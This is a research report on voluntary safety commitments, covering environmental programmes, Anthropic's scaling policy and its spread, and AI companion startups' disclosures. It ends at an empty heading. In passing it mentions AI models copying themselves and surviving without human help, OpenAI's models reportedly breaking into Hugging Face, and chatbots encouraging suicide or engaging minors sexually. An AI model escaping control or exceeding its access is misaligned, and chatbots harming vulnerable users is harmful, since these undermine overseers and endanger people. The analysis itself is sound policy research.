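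Sustainable Slopes, a voluntary programme for American ski resorts, relied on participants to monitor themselves. Rivera, de Leon and Koerber (2006) found that taking part was not associated with better environmental performance. Ski resorts are much smaller than power companies, so the result suggests that small businesses can also sign up without doing better.

Some evaluations are more favourable. Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih used data on manufacturers instead of power companies to examine the greenhouse gas registry and Climate Wise, a similar programme with more technical help. According to RFF's *The Performance of Voluntary Climate Programs*, they concluded that voluntary programmes can reduce emissions, but that people should not expect very dramatic results.

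The best results come from ISO 14001, for which outside auditors check that a site has a working system for managing its environmental effects. Potoski and Prakash (2005) and Toffel (2006) used different methods to compare certified sites with uncertified ones over time, and both found that certified sites cut their pollution more, even though the public could not see the audit results.

King and colleagues (2005) found no link between certification and lower emissions. Some of the earliest favourable studies were weak. One surveyed only certified companies, and in two others the people judging whether certification had worked had probably chosen it themselves.

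Responsible Care copied its audits from ISO 14001, but they had no discernible effect on emissions, possibly because the American association required every member to be audited. Most companies choose ISO 14001 for themselves, and those companies may already intend to improve. However, some large customers require certification, so the choice is not always voluntary.

### Being watched and being threatened

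In Lyon and Maxwell's model, a penalty deters a firm according to its expected loss, so a 60 percent chance of losing 100 deters exactly as much as a 10 percent chance of losing 600. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that real companies responded quite differently to likely penalties and large ones.

"Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic" (Short and Toffel, 2010) examines American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had promised to police their own compliance. Sites were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment or had a poor compliance record.

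Short and Toffel's explanation is that self-regulation depends partly on managers' sense of obligation, which threats can undermine. A manager who promises because of a threatening letter may do only enough to make the threat go away. Selection could also explain part of the result, since regulators have more reason to threaten sites they already distrust. The companies under heavy surveillance also faced possible fines from inspectors, so the finding does not mean that punishment is useless.

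A recent experiment gives another reason to doubt that fines are enough. Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim (2025), in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment*, tested climate pledges, fines for breaking them and evaluation by other participants, both separately and together. Groups voted on pledges that their members proposed, and the agreements did not reduce emissions. The experiment was about cooperation between countries, which have no government above them. Still, fining people for breaking a promise has little effect if they can promise very little, and a firm that writes its own pledge can also promise very little.

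### Where the evidence agrees

| Programme | Who checked participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greenhouse gas registry, power companies | Companies chose their own scope and starting point | Reported cuts while emissions rose |
| Climate Challenge | Energy department reviewed companies' own reports, with no penalties | No benefit overall, though early joiners were cleaner |
| 33/50 | No outside audit, but releases were public | Disputed |
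| Sustainable Slopes | Participants themselves | No better than other resorts |
| Responsible Care from 2005 | Outside auditors examined procedures | No discernible effect on emissions |
| ISO 14001 | Outside auditors examined procedures | Cleaner sites in some studies but not others |

This list shows no undisputed success for any programme without outside audits. Self-reporting may not have caused the failures, because these programmes also tended to lack penalties and firm targets. Firms that had already invested in doing better were more likely to keep their promises, both in Climate Challenge and among Short and Toffel's industrial sites. In the food marketing studies, pledges also did somewhat better when companies could not write their own definitions.

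The studies conflict most on the effect of outside pressure. The threat of regulation seems to have improved Canadian companies' climate plans and brought the more serious American utilities into Climate Challenge, but explicit threats made industrial sites less likely to keep their promises. Perhaps the general prospect of regulation gives a whole industry a reason to perform well, while a threat against one site gives its managers a reason to look compliant, though no study here tests this directly.

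Findings on how campaigners affect participation conflict. The 2007 account of the greenhouse gas registry reported that companies in states with many environmental group members were more likely to join. In the published version, Kim and Lyon instead concluded that pressure from these groups made companies less likely to join, perhaps because the groups saw the registry as greenwash.

### Why small firms are more exposed

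An outside audit takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, so a small firm is more likely to check its own figures, often by asking the people whose work the figures describe.

A firm with few incidents can also appear to improve by chance. Suppose a firm expects ten serious incidents a year and its product never changes. In about one year in eight, it will have six or fewer, and it can truthfully announce a fall of at least 40 percent from its usual level. A firm that expects 1,000 incidents will almost never see a fall that large by chance. The small firm can therefore seem to be getting safer without manipulating its figures, by publicising its good years more than its bad ones.

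The reputational risk of a selective report varies among small firms. A little-known startup has less to lose from a scandal than a household brand, and campaigners have less reason to investigate it, so its expected penalty is lower. But a startup whose main selling point is its honesty could lose most of its customers over a misleading report. Growth may add to the temptation. The University of Michigan's *Brownwashing* describes research by Lyon in which companies greenwashed more often if they were growing or needed regulators to approve a new project.

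A small firm's safety report is harder to separate from its safety work, because in a company of fifty people the person who writes the report may also be the person who can fix the problem. The firm can lose that advantage when the person leaves, and it may have nobody else who knows how to produce the figures. If it then stops publishing or switches to an easier measure, few outsiders are likely to notice.

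## What happened after Anthropic published its AI safety policy in 2023?

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, published a policy that set safeguards according to its AI models' abilities, and promised to stop training more powerful models if the safeguards weren't ready. By early 2026 eleven other companies had published similar documents, and California, New York and the European Union had begun to require them. Anthropic's example probably shaped these documents, but requests and deadlines from governments seem to have done more to spread them. Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training in February 2026.

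Such a document is called a frontier safety policy. In it, an AI developer states publicly which model capabilities would trigger which safeguards. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day.

Anthropic was then much smaller than OpenAI or Google, but it only partly met the definition of a small firm used so far, because it already had influence with governments. It was one of seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July 2023, and the British government put it on a similar list that autumn.

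### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) sorted models into "AI Safety Levels", borrowing the idea from American rules for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it could complete half of a list of tasks testing for an early ability to copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

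Each level required safeguards, such as security strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the model. If a model approached the next level before those safeguards were in place, Anthropic would pause training.

The tests were timed to keep a model from becoming dangerous between them. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at 60 units of "effective compute", a measure of computing power that also counts better training methods. Anthropic aimed to set its tests to give a warning at a sixth of that, 10 units, and to test every time effective compute grew fourfold. If the tests gave no warning at just under 10 units, the next round would come at just under 40, still short of 60. The scheme depends on good tests, and Anthropic admitted that the science of designing them was young.

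The policy combined a transparency pledge with a much more demanding promise about conduct. Anthropic would publish test results "where possible" and post any policy change before acting on it. But it would run the tests itself, and its board could amend the policy after consulting a trust whose members had no financial stake in the company. Anthropic also reserved the right to loosen its limits in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly building dangerous AI.

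Writing the policy took fairly little work. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive recalled spending 10 to 20 percent of his time on it for three months, while a co-founder spent half of theirs. Together that is about two months of full-time work. Complying with the policy took far more, including a lot of hiring.

### Who followed, and when

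| Date | What companies published | Nearby request or deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Anthropic's policy | British request, the same month |
| 27 October 2023 | Summaries by seven companies, including Anthropic | British summit the following week |
| 18 December 2023 | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | None |
| 17 May 2024 | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Seoul summit four days later |
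| 21 May 2024 | Promise by 16 companies to publish frameworks | Signed at the Seoul summit |
| February 2025 | Frameworks by Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, among others | Paris summit, the deadline set in Seoul |

Anthropic (2026) takes some credit for OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopting broadly similar frameworks, which it says they did "within a few months". OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight.

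The dates in the second column complicate Anthropic's account, because nearly every company published within days or weeks of a summit where a government expected it to have something to show. OpenAI is the exception, but it had announced its framework in October, in its response to the British government.

### Did Anthropic cause it?

The main rival explanation is the British government's influence. Before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the government asked leading developers to describe their policies in nine areas. Its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) lists these areas, starting with "responsible capability scaling", its name for much the same idea as Anthropic's. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced Google DeepMind's framework, used the government's term for the approach the company was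 following and did not mention Anthropic.

However, the British request cannot have prompted Anthropic to start if Amodei's three months ran up to publication. Anthropic would then have begun by June, and the request came in September, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. When ministers described responsible capability scaling as something several companies were already doing, only Anthropic had a finished policy. So Anthropic may have influenced its competitors partly by giving a government a working example, as Amodei hoped. He called such policies a prototype for regulation.

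Both have a common cause, though. Amodei credited the idea to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit whose evaluation team, ARC Evals, later became the independent group METR. A week after Anthropic published its policy, the team published its own template, *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (METR, 2023), and disclosed that it had been consulting several parties. It expected more than one developer to adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. A footnote pointed to statements on responsible scaling by Anthropic, the British technology secretary and a California state senator. The Alignment Research Center had also tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, as well as a model from Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had direct contact with the people who invented the idea, regardless of what Anthropic did.

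OpenAI also had other reasons. In its response to the British government, OpenAI (2023) described a board that it ran jointly with Microsoft to approve the release of powerful models. The board, which had already reviewed GPT-4, shared some features with responsible scaling policies. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* tied the company's plans to the summit and to the White House commitments.

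Still, OpenAI clearly knew of Anthropic's policy or the template behind it. It told the British that it was not using the name "Responsible Scaling Policy" because capabilities can jump without an increase in scale. When the framework came out in December, OpenAI (2023) thanked other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. This is unusually good evidence of influence, whereas Verizon and AT&T never acknowledged the small phone company that published before them.

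The other eight areas on the British list offer a rough check, because no company had made a comparable first move in them. OpenAI still answered on all nine, which suggests that the large companies would have published something about scaling in October 2023 with or without Anthropic. I would guess that Anthropic's policy made OpenAI's framework come sooner and contain more, and that it had less effect on the companies that published in 2025. Minutes of those companies' meetings could prove this guess wrong, but nobody has published any.

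### What the Seoul companies signed

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) turned the idea into a voluntary code. Sixteen companies from the United States, Europe, Asia and the Middle East agreed to define thresholds at which risks would be intolerable and to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. They also committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below the thresholds.

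On paper, the promise to stop had spread to 16 companies within eight months. But each company set its own thresholds, and no one was responsible for checking them. The frameworks also varied in firmness. OpenAI's December 2023 version barred it from releasing a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind promised only a "mitigation plan" that would weigh benefits against risks, and described its framework as exploratory. In *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a critic on the Effective Altruism Forum hoped that the company had simply been rushing to publish before Seoul.

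Several signatories missed the deadline. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list updated until at least late 2025, names six companies that had agreed to the commitments but published no framework. Four of them, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI, were among the original 16 signatories. Of the other 12, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices, and ten had published the kind of document they had promised.

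Four developers had earlier agreed at Bletchley to let governments test their models before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### How the companies score

Researchers have graded the companies in several ways, and the results depend a good deal on what they count.

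| Study | What it scored | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 16 companies' public evidence of keeping the White House commitments | Average 53%, best 83% (OpenAI) |
| Stelling and colleagues | 12 frontier safety frameworks, on 65 criteria | From 8% to 35% |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | What developers disclose about their models, out of 100 | Average 40, down from 58 in 2024 |
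| AI Safety Index | Eight companies' safety practices, graded by experts | Best grade C+ |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and looked for public evidence that each company had kept them. The average score for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. A company that protects its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero, so the score measures disclosure better than security.

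*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks published after Seoul with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It estimates that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score only 52 percent. Almost none of the frameworks specified when the company would pause development. The standard is strict, and a young industry would probably do badly on it even with good intentions. But the missing pause thresholds are hard to excuse, because the companies had promised at Seoul to define which risks they would not tolerate.

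*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues, covers a wider range of subjects, including training data, computing power and the effects of models once people use them. Part of the fall from 58 to 40 comes from new questions and newly added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, which scored 14. IBM came first with 95, although it had not published a frontier safety framework. The leading developers that had published one scored in the middle, so publishing a safety policy evidently does not make a company open about everything else.

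The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asks a panel of experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI both received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI smarter than people. The grades rest on the judgment of a few experts, but they are consistent with the other studies' findings that the best-known policies are far from complete.

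### When publishing became law

In July 2025 the European Union finished a code of practice that developers can follow to meet the safety duties in its AI Act. In September, California passed SB 53, which requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act is similar.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, describes the companies' voluntary frameworks as a foundation for all three sets of rules. Anthropic claims only that the principles behind the frameworks helped inform the rules. California passed its AI law two years after Anthropic published its policy, but did not make cleaning-product companies list their ingredients until fifteen years after Seventh Generation first did so.

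The laws also changed what the voluntary documents are for. Anthropic now has a separate compliance framework for its legal duties. OpenAI published one too, and reserves its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond the law. A company can therefore loosen part of its voluntary policy without changing its legal document. The laws will keep companies publishing, but mostly let them decide how much risk is too much.

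### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic's policy changed the company's own conduct for a while. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including software that detects and blocks requests for help with biological weapons. The company says that the policy led teams to treat these safeguards as a condition of release, and that some other companies built similar filters. Although these claims are self-reported, evaluators could not find a comparable effect of Responsible Care on emissions.

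On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version that no longer committed it to pause. Anthropic said its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing them did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory study had not settled the question, partly because better models came out before such studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted more slowly than it expected, and that some of the safeguards it had planned for later levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND had judged its own highest security standard, meant to stop the best-equipped spies, to be "currently not possible".

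Competition was behind these reasons. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive told TIME it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise had already been weakening. METR's 2023 template allowed a developer to continue if others' recklessness made stopping pointless, provided it openly admitted that continuing was no longer safe. Anthropic's first version limited this exception to extreme emergencies. According to Williams and Freund, its second version, in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI added a similar clause to its framework in April 2025. Each company's limits had come to depend on the others', so the practice could collapse as one firm after another abandoned it.

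Anthropic offered more disclosure in exchange. It now has to publish a "roadmap" of safety goals, on which it grades itself, and a risk report every three to six months that includes some models it uses only internally. It kept its level 3 safeguards and promised to try to match any competitor's better safeguards if the cost is comparable. Outside experts must review the risk reports only under certain conditions, which Anthropic's models had not met as of February.

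Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, but they later came to agree with most of it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They also point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, since admitting it could be ruinously expensive. They remained concerned that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies without publishing anything extra.

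I find their argument about honesty persuasive but think it understates the promise's value. A pause would have been costly and public, so governments would have learned far more from it than they can from a report. If a company reports that the danger is too high and carries on anyway, it is not obvious what readers are supposed to do with the report.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its word, and some now considered AI companies' safety commitments worthless. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited the February decision. Signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and people who want AI to advance faster, according to The Next Web's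 *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

This looks like the treatment BP received when campaigners gave it a greenwash award and paid less attention to Exxon. Critics can't accuse a company of breaking a promise to pause if it never made one. But by November Anthropic was one of the leading developers and was preparing to go public, so it would have attracted close attention even without the pledge.

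### New pledges in late 2026

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, along with OpenAI's president, met President Trump and signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to check that the controls work, have outsiders evaluate them, and set up an independent board committee to review progress.

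The meeting followed a series of security incidents, most notably one in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way of enforcing it. The agreement served in place of a federal law, which Trump opposes. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described it as a start.

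Anthropic had promised much of this in 2023, when it appointed an officer to oversee its policy and report to the board every quarter. The agreement goes further in one respect, by calling for outside evaluation from every signatory. The four points do not include a capability at which a company has to stop.

In early December the White House's AI task force and the companies agreed on deadlines of 31 December 2026 for the internal teams and outside evaluators, and 31 January 2027 for the controls and board committees. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, could not establish what would happen to a company that missed them. Deadlines did get many companies to publish before the Paris summit, so these may well produce teams and committees too, but it is unclear whether the committees will be able to delay a profitable model.

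The same week, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the Dumfries House Principles, ten statements that grew out of a meeting King Charles III hosted in Scotland. The signatories agreed to build AI that is "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keep humans in control. It is unclear whether the principles are binding, and it would be difficult to show that a company had broken them, as with a startup's promise to be open about safety.

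### Documents without limits

Publishing a frontier safety policy has become a norm among the largest Western developers, by the tests used for cleaning products and phone companies. Most of them do it, a large company that stopped would now be in legal trouble in California, and the practice no longer depends on Anthropic. Binding limits have not become a norm by the same tests. Even the companies that accepted them at Seoul mostly did not define when they would stop developing or deploying a model, and nobody has penalised them for that. Anthropic, which went first, has withdrawn its own commitment.

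Writing a policy is a smaller sacrifice than pausing, which largely explains this. Anthropic's policy took two of its leaders the equivalent of two months. A developer that paused could lose its place in the market, and every competitor that carried on would share the benefit.

A small firm acting alone, such as a maker of AI companions, would lack much of what helped Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive presented the policy to the governments at Bletchley Park, which then asked every large competitor for the same thing. An outside group had also written a template that OpenAI could use without appearing to copy a rival, though OpenAI still chose a different name for its version. Market share seems to have mattered less, since Anthropic had little in 2023.

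## What do consumer AI startups disclose about safety?

Makers of AI companions describe their safeguards but publish very little about how well they work. The best figures come from Australia's online safety regulator, which legally required four of these companies to answer its questions. In November 2025, under pressure from lawsuits and politicians, Character.AI, the most popular of the four, stopped under-18s from holding open-ended chats. There is little sign that competitors copied it.

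### The companies and the people who use them

Character.AI lets users chat with characters that anyone can create, such as cartoon heroes and supposed therapists. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), it had about 20 million users in October 2025, about a tenth of them under 18. Chai is similar and had about 5 million users in 2023. Nomi lets each user design a private companion, and Chub AI has a searchable collection of companions, some sexually explicit.

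*Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps* reports a 2026 survey by Australia's eSafety Commissioner of 1,950 children aged 10 to 17. Eight percent had used an AI companion. Five percent had used Character.AI, 1 percent Chai, and less than 1 percent each Chub AI and Nomi. Character.AI is therefore large among companion apps, though small compared with OpenAI, and the other three are closer to the small firms this research is meant to help. The regulator did not question the company behind Replika, one of the oldest companion apps.

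The most serious harms involve suicide. In 2023 a Belgian man took his life after long conversations with a Chai chatbot, and in 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after forming a sexual and romantic attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI. Companion chatbots have also drawn children into sexual conversations, and some users try to get them to produce illegal sexual material about minors.

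### What the companies choose to publish

Chai published a safety document, *The Chai Platform's AI Safety Framework* (Lu, Korshuk and colleagues, 2023), earlier than most consumer AI startups. According to the document, the company screens each new character by running it through thousands of logged conversations, and software discards the character if its replies look unsafe. The company also keeps a record of every conversation so that staff can investigate complaints.

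The paper gives one measure of the results, the share of words in users' conversations that appear in a dictionary of words about hate, self-harm, sex and violence. It reports that this share fell after updates in June 2022, October 2022 and March 2023, and concludes that the model is safe to release.

The score can be better for a harmful reply than for a helpful one, so that conclusion doesn't follow. If a user hints at suicide and the chatbot encourages them without using any word in the dictionary, the conversation scores zero. If the chatbot instead gives the number of a suicide prevention line, the word "suicide" probably counts against it.

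The score also combines harms of very different severity. Chai reported about 2 million conversations a day of roughly 500 words each, or about a billion words a day. If 10 million of those words were sexual and 100,000 concerned self-harm, the score would be 1.01 percent. Removing every word about self-harm would lower the score only to 1.00 percent. Lu and colleagues admit that a single measure of safety is hard to define, but they do not publish separate figures for each category, which would have been easy.

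Chai now also has a safety page, the *Safety Center*, which says that the app is for adults only, that an outside company, Persona, estimates users' ages from a selfie or checks their identity documents, and that software scans every message for self-harm. When a user expresses an intention to self-harm, the app refers them to crisis services. Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* makes similar commitments for the company's chatbot, Pi, and adds that Inflection tests its models for replies that could encourage suicide.

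Both companies may have published these protocols because a California law now requires operators of companion chatbots to have one and post it online. Chai's page lists Australia's emergency number first and explains how to complain to the eSafety Commissioner, which suggests the company wrote it partly for the Australian regulator.

Character.AI's announcement of its limits on users under 18 did not cite any internal safety research, according to Futurism. The company promised to set up and fund a non-profit AI Safety Lab, which might publish such research.

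When eSafety contacted Nomi and Chub AI, neither company's terms of service specifically prohibited using the chatbot to encourage suicide or give instructions for it.

### What Australia required four companies to disclose

On 16 October 2025 eSafety sent legal notices to Character.AI, Chai, Nomi and Chub AI, asking how they had protected children between July and September. Companies that ignore such a notice can face civil penalties. eSafety published a summary of the answers in March 2026 but did not test whether they were true. It said that receiving a notice did not mean a company was worse than others.

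None of the four startups had robust age checks. They relied on app store ratings or self-reported ages, and Apple's ratings restricted downloads only if parents had turned on parental controls. Chai took no action even when it found users under its minimum age.

| July to September 2025 | Character.AI | Chai | Nomi | Chub AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Directed users to help when it detected self-harm in their messages | Yes | No | No | No |
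| Confirmed reports about self-harm | 642 | 28 | 2 | Not in its rules |
| Confirmed reports about child sexual abuse material | 1,527 | 8 | 2 | 47 |
| Confirmed reports about pornography | 3,164 | 504 | 0 | Not in its rules |

None of Nomi's seven employees worked full time on safety, which is unsurprising for such a small company. Nomi told eSafety that staff shared the work. Chai has less of an excuse, since it announced annual revenue of $68 million a few months later.

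The companies also differed in how much they checked users' messages and chatbots' replies. Character.AI said it screened users' messages on every model. Nomi did not screen them for self-harm on half of its models, including its own main one, and Chub AI did not screen them for self-harm at all. Chub AI did not check its chatbots' replies either, and instead chose models it thought were less likely to produce adult content. eSafety gives conflicting figures for Nomi's replies, reporting in one passage that Nomi left 17 percent of its models unchecked for self-harm and in another that it left 83 percent unchecked.

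The regulator also asked how often each safety tool made mistakes. Chub AI did not know. Nomi used to have figures for some of its tools but no longer recorded them, and Chai could only rate its tools' error rates as high, medium or low. Companies like these would have to start measuring their error rates before they could publish them every quarter. In disclosure theory, a firm that withholds its figures can go unnoticed when other firms truthfully have none to report.

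Character.AI said that its methods did not produce a standard error rate, but that it did estimate how common harmful content was on its service. This estimate is close to the figure a safety pledge should contain. Chai described two internal measures, including one of how often users talked about prohibited topics. eSafety's report does not give the results of any of these measurements.

### Why more reports can mean better detection

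Character.AI had 23 times as many confirmed reports about self-harm as Chai, but it also had more users. The figures don't include how many conversations each company handled, so they don't show whether Character.AI was more dangerous.

A company also counts harmful content only if its rules forbid the content, a user reports it and someone at the company confirms the report. Suppose two equally popular apps each have 1,000 harmful conversations in three months. The first has an obvious reporting button and enough staff, so users report 300 of the conversations and staff confirm 240. The second hides its button and has one part-time moderator, so users report 50 and the moderator confirms 20. The second app looks 12 times safer, although both had the same number of harmful conversations.

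A company's rules affect its count of confirmed breaches. Chub AI's terms, for example, did not mention self-harm, so it had no such breaches to confirm. All 47 of its reports about child sexual abuse material came from outside specialists and concerned drawings. Nomi's count of zero for pornography may also be uninformative, because a user who asks a private companion for sexual content has no reason to complain about receiving it.

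A small firm that counts harms carefully will report a higher total, so competitors that barely look for harm will seem safer. This discourages small firms from publishing their figures. Publishing the number of conversations too would help, as would having an outsider check a random sample of them, because a random sample doesn't depend on users reporting harm.

### What changed after the notices

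All four companies changed something, and eSafety welcomed the changes.

| Company | Change | Other pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | Ended open-ended chat for under-18s, and introduced age checks in Australia in early 2026 | American lawsuits and a proposed federal ban |
| Chai | Ended free access in Australia by 8 March 2026, and began redirecting messages about self-harm | Australian rules that took effect on 9 March |
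| Nomi | Added a permanent instruction against encouraging self-harm, and promised further age checks | The same Australian rules |
| Chub AI | Blocked Australian users | The same Australian rules |

The notices probably caused some of this, but the new Australian rules make it hard to say how much. The rules require companion chatbots to offer crisis information and to keep sexually explicit and similar content from children, either by not producing it or by checking ages. A company that breaks the rules and ignores a direction to comply can face penalties of up to A$49.5 million. Chai ended free access one day before the rules took effect. Its safety page lists paid subscriptions as one of its age checks. This makes some sense because fewer children can pay, but subscriptions also bring in money.

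The date of Chub AI's withdrawal is less clear. eSafety says it happened while the regulator was engaging with companies, but dates it to 1 October 2025, more than two weeks before it sent the notices. Either the date is wrong or Chub AI left for another reason, such as the coming rules. Before it left, Australians who searched for some companions saw a message that the law restricted those companions, followed by "Please use a VPN" (a VPN can hide a user's location).

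Chub AI's withdrawal from Australia protected most children there from the service but did not make it any safer for children elsewhere. A regulator can force a company to disclose its safety record, but a company with few customers in the regulator's country may find it cheaper to leave than to make its product safer.

### Did Chai break a promise?

In February 2026 Chai announced that it was developing software to detect suicidal users in real time and that it trained its chatbots to point them towards helplines. A month later, eSafety reported that Chai had not directed users to help when it detected self-harm between July and September 2025. The announcement could still be accurate, because Chai could have added the safeguards after September. eSafety lists similar improvements among the changes Chai made after receiving its notice.

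A fairer test is to compare the finding with what Chai had said before 2025.

| When | What Chai said |
|---|---|
| 2023, after the Belgian man's death | Anyone discussing something unsafe would see a helpful text |
| June 2023 | It screened characters and logged conversations, with no mention of helplines |
| In its answers to eSafety | A separate model replied to messages about self-harm and gave "resources" |
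| February 2026 | It was developing a suicide detector, and its chatbots should refer users to helplines |

Fox News quotes Chai's co-founder, William Beauchamp, as saying that staff had "worked around the clock" on the feature after hearing of the death. The feature would show text under the conversation, as Twitter and Instagram do. If it was still working in 2025, it is hard to see why eSafety found that Chai did not direct users to help.

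There are several possible explanations. Chai may have dropped the feature, shown it only for some messages, or shown sympathetic text that didn't name a helpline. Chai's answer also conflicts with eSafety's finding, since the company said its replacement model provided resources and tried to calm the user. It may have been describing the system it was still introducing at the time. The evidence is enough to doubt that Chai fully kept its 2023 promise, but not to show that Beauchamp was lying when he made it.

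If Chai had published how many users saw the text each month, readers would have noticed if the number fell to zero. Instead, the promise depended on Chai continuing to show the text, and few outsiders were checking whether it did.

In its announcement, Chai (2026) says that it takes "all necessary safety measures to ensure our users do not self-harm", which no company could guarantee. It refers readers to the 2023 paper for its methods, though that paper does not describe a suicide detector or referrals to helplines. Chai also says that its procedures reflect the requirements of the EU's AI Act and an American government framework for managing AI risk. But when eSafety asked which safety frameworks the company had used in mid-2025, Chai reported only that it had tested its models by trying to provoke bad behaviour. Although Chai says it wants to "set a precedent", the announcement gives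 precise figures for revenue and valuation but none for safety.

### Character.AI's limits on teenagers

On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November. Until then, it would limit their chats to two hours a day and lower that limit over the following weeks, Fortune (2025) reported. The company would offer teenagers alternatives, such as making videos and stories with its characters. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, told CNBC that he hoped the step "raises the bar for everybody else", according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*.

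The ban was a promise about conduct, and Anand expected it to drive away more teenage users. He had said that earlier protections for them, such as filtered characters and reports for parents, had already lost the company much of its under-18 audience, according to BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids*.

Lawsuits played a large part in the ban, although the announcement did not mention them. In October 2024, on the day Setzer's family sued Character.AI over his death, the company introduced measures to stop its chatbots having sexual conversations with minors. It must have prepared them beforehand, but the timing suggests it was thinking about the case. More families sued over the following year (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*, 2025). Character.AI gave news reports and questions from regulators as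 reasons for the ban. The day before the announcement, senators had proposed banning AI companions for minors, and eSafety's notice had arrived less than two weeks earlier.

Character.AI faced so many pressures at once that nobody outside the company can say which one was decisive. It is safer to say that the company did not act until it had a lot to lose by waiting. A competitor without lawsuits would have had less reason to do the same.

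### Whether competitors followed

The clearest evidence suggests that other firms did not copy Character.AI. Axios' *OpenAI and Character.AI tighten safety after chatbot-linked suicides* (2025) reports that OpenAI also tightened its safeguards that week, but in a different way. OpenAI updated ChatGPT to respond better to people in distress two days before Character.AI's announcement, so it was not copying. It had already given parents some control over their children's accounts. A year later, it was offering a version of ChatGPT made for teenagers.

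On 17 November 2025, eight days before its deadline for the ban, Character.AI joined OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind at a Stanford workshop on AI companions, according to *AI Companions* (2026). The workshop gave the other companies a chance to learn from Character.AI directly, but there has been no sign that it led any of them to end teenage chat.

Chai says it is an adults-only app, so it had no teenage service to close, but it could copy Character.AI's enforcement of age limits. Its age checks are now stricter than in 2025, though Australian law explains the change better than Character.AI's example does.

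Competitors also had a commercial reason to wait. Some of the teenagers who left Character.AI probably looked for another chatbot, and any company that stayed open to them could gain users. A similar problem arises in disclosure theory, where a firm may do better by attracting the customers that its more careful rival turns away.

### The bankruptcy

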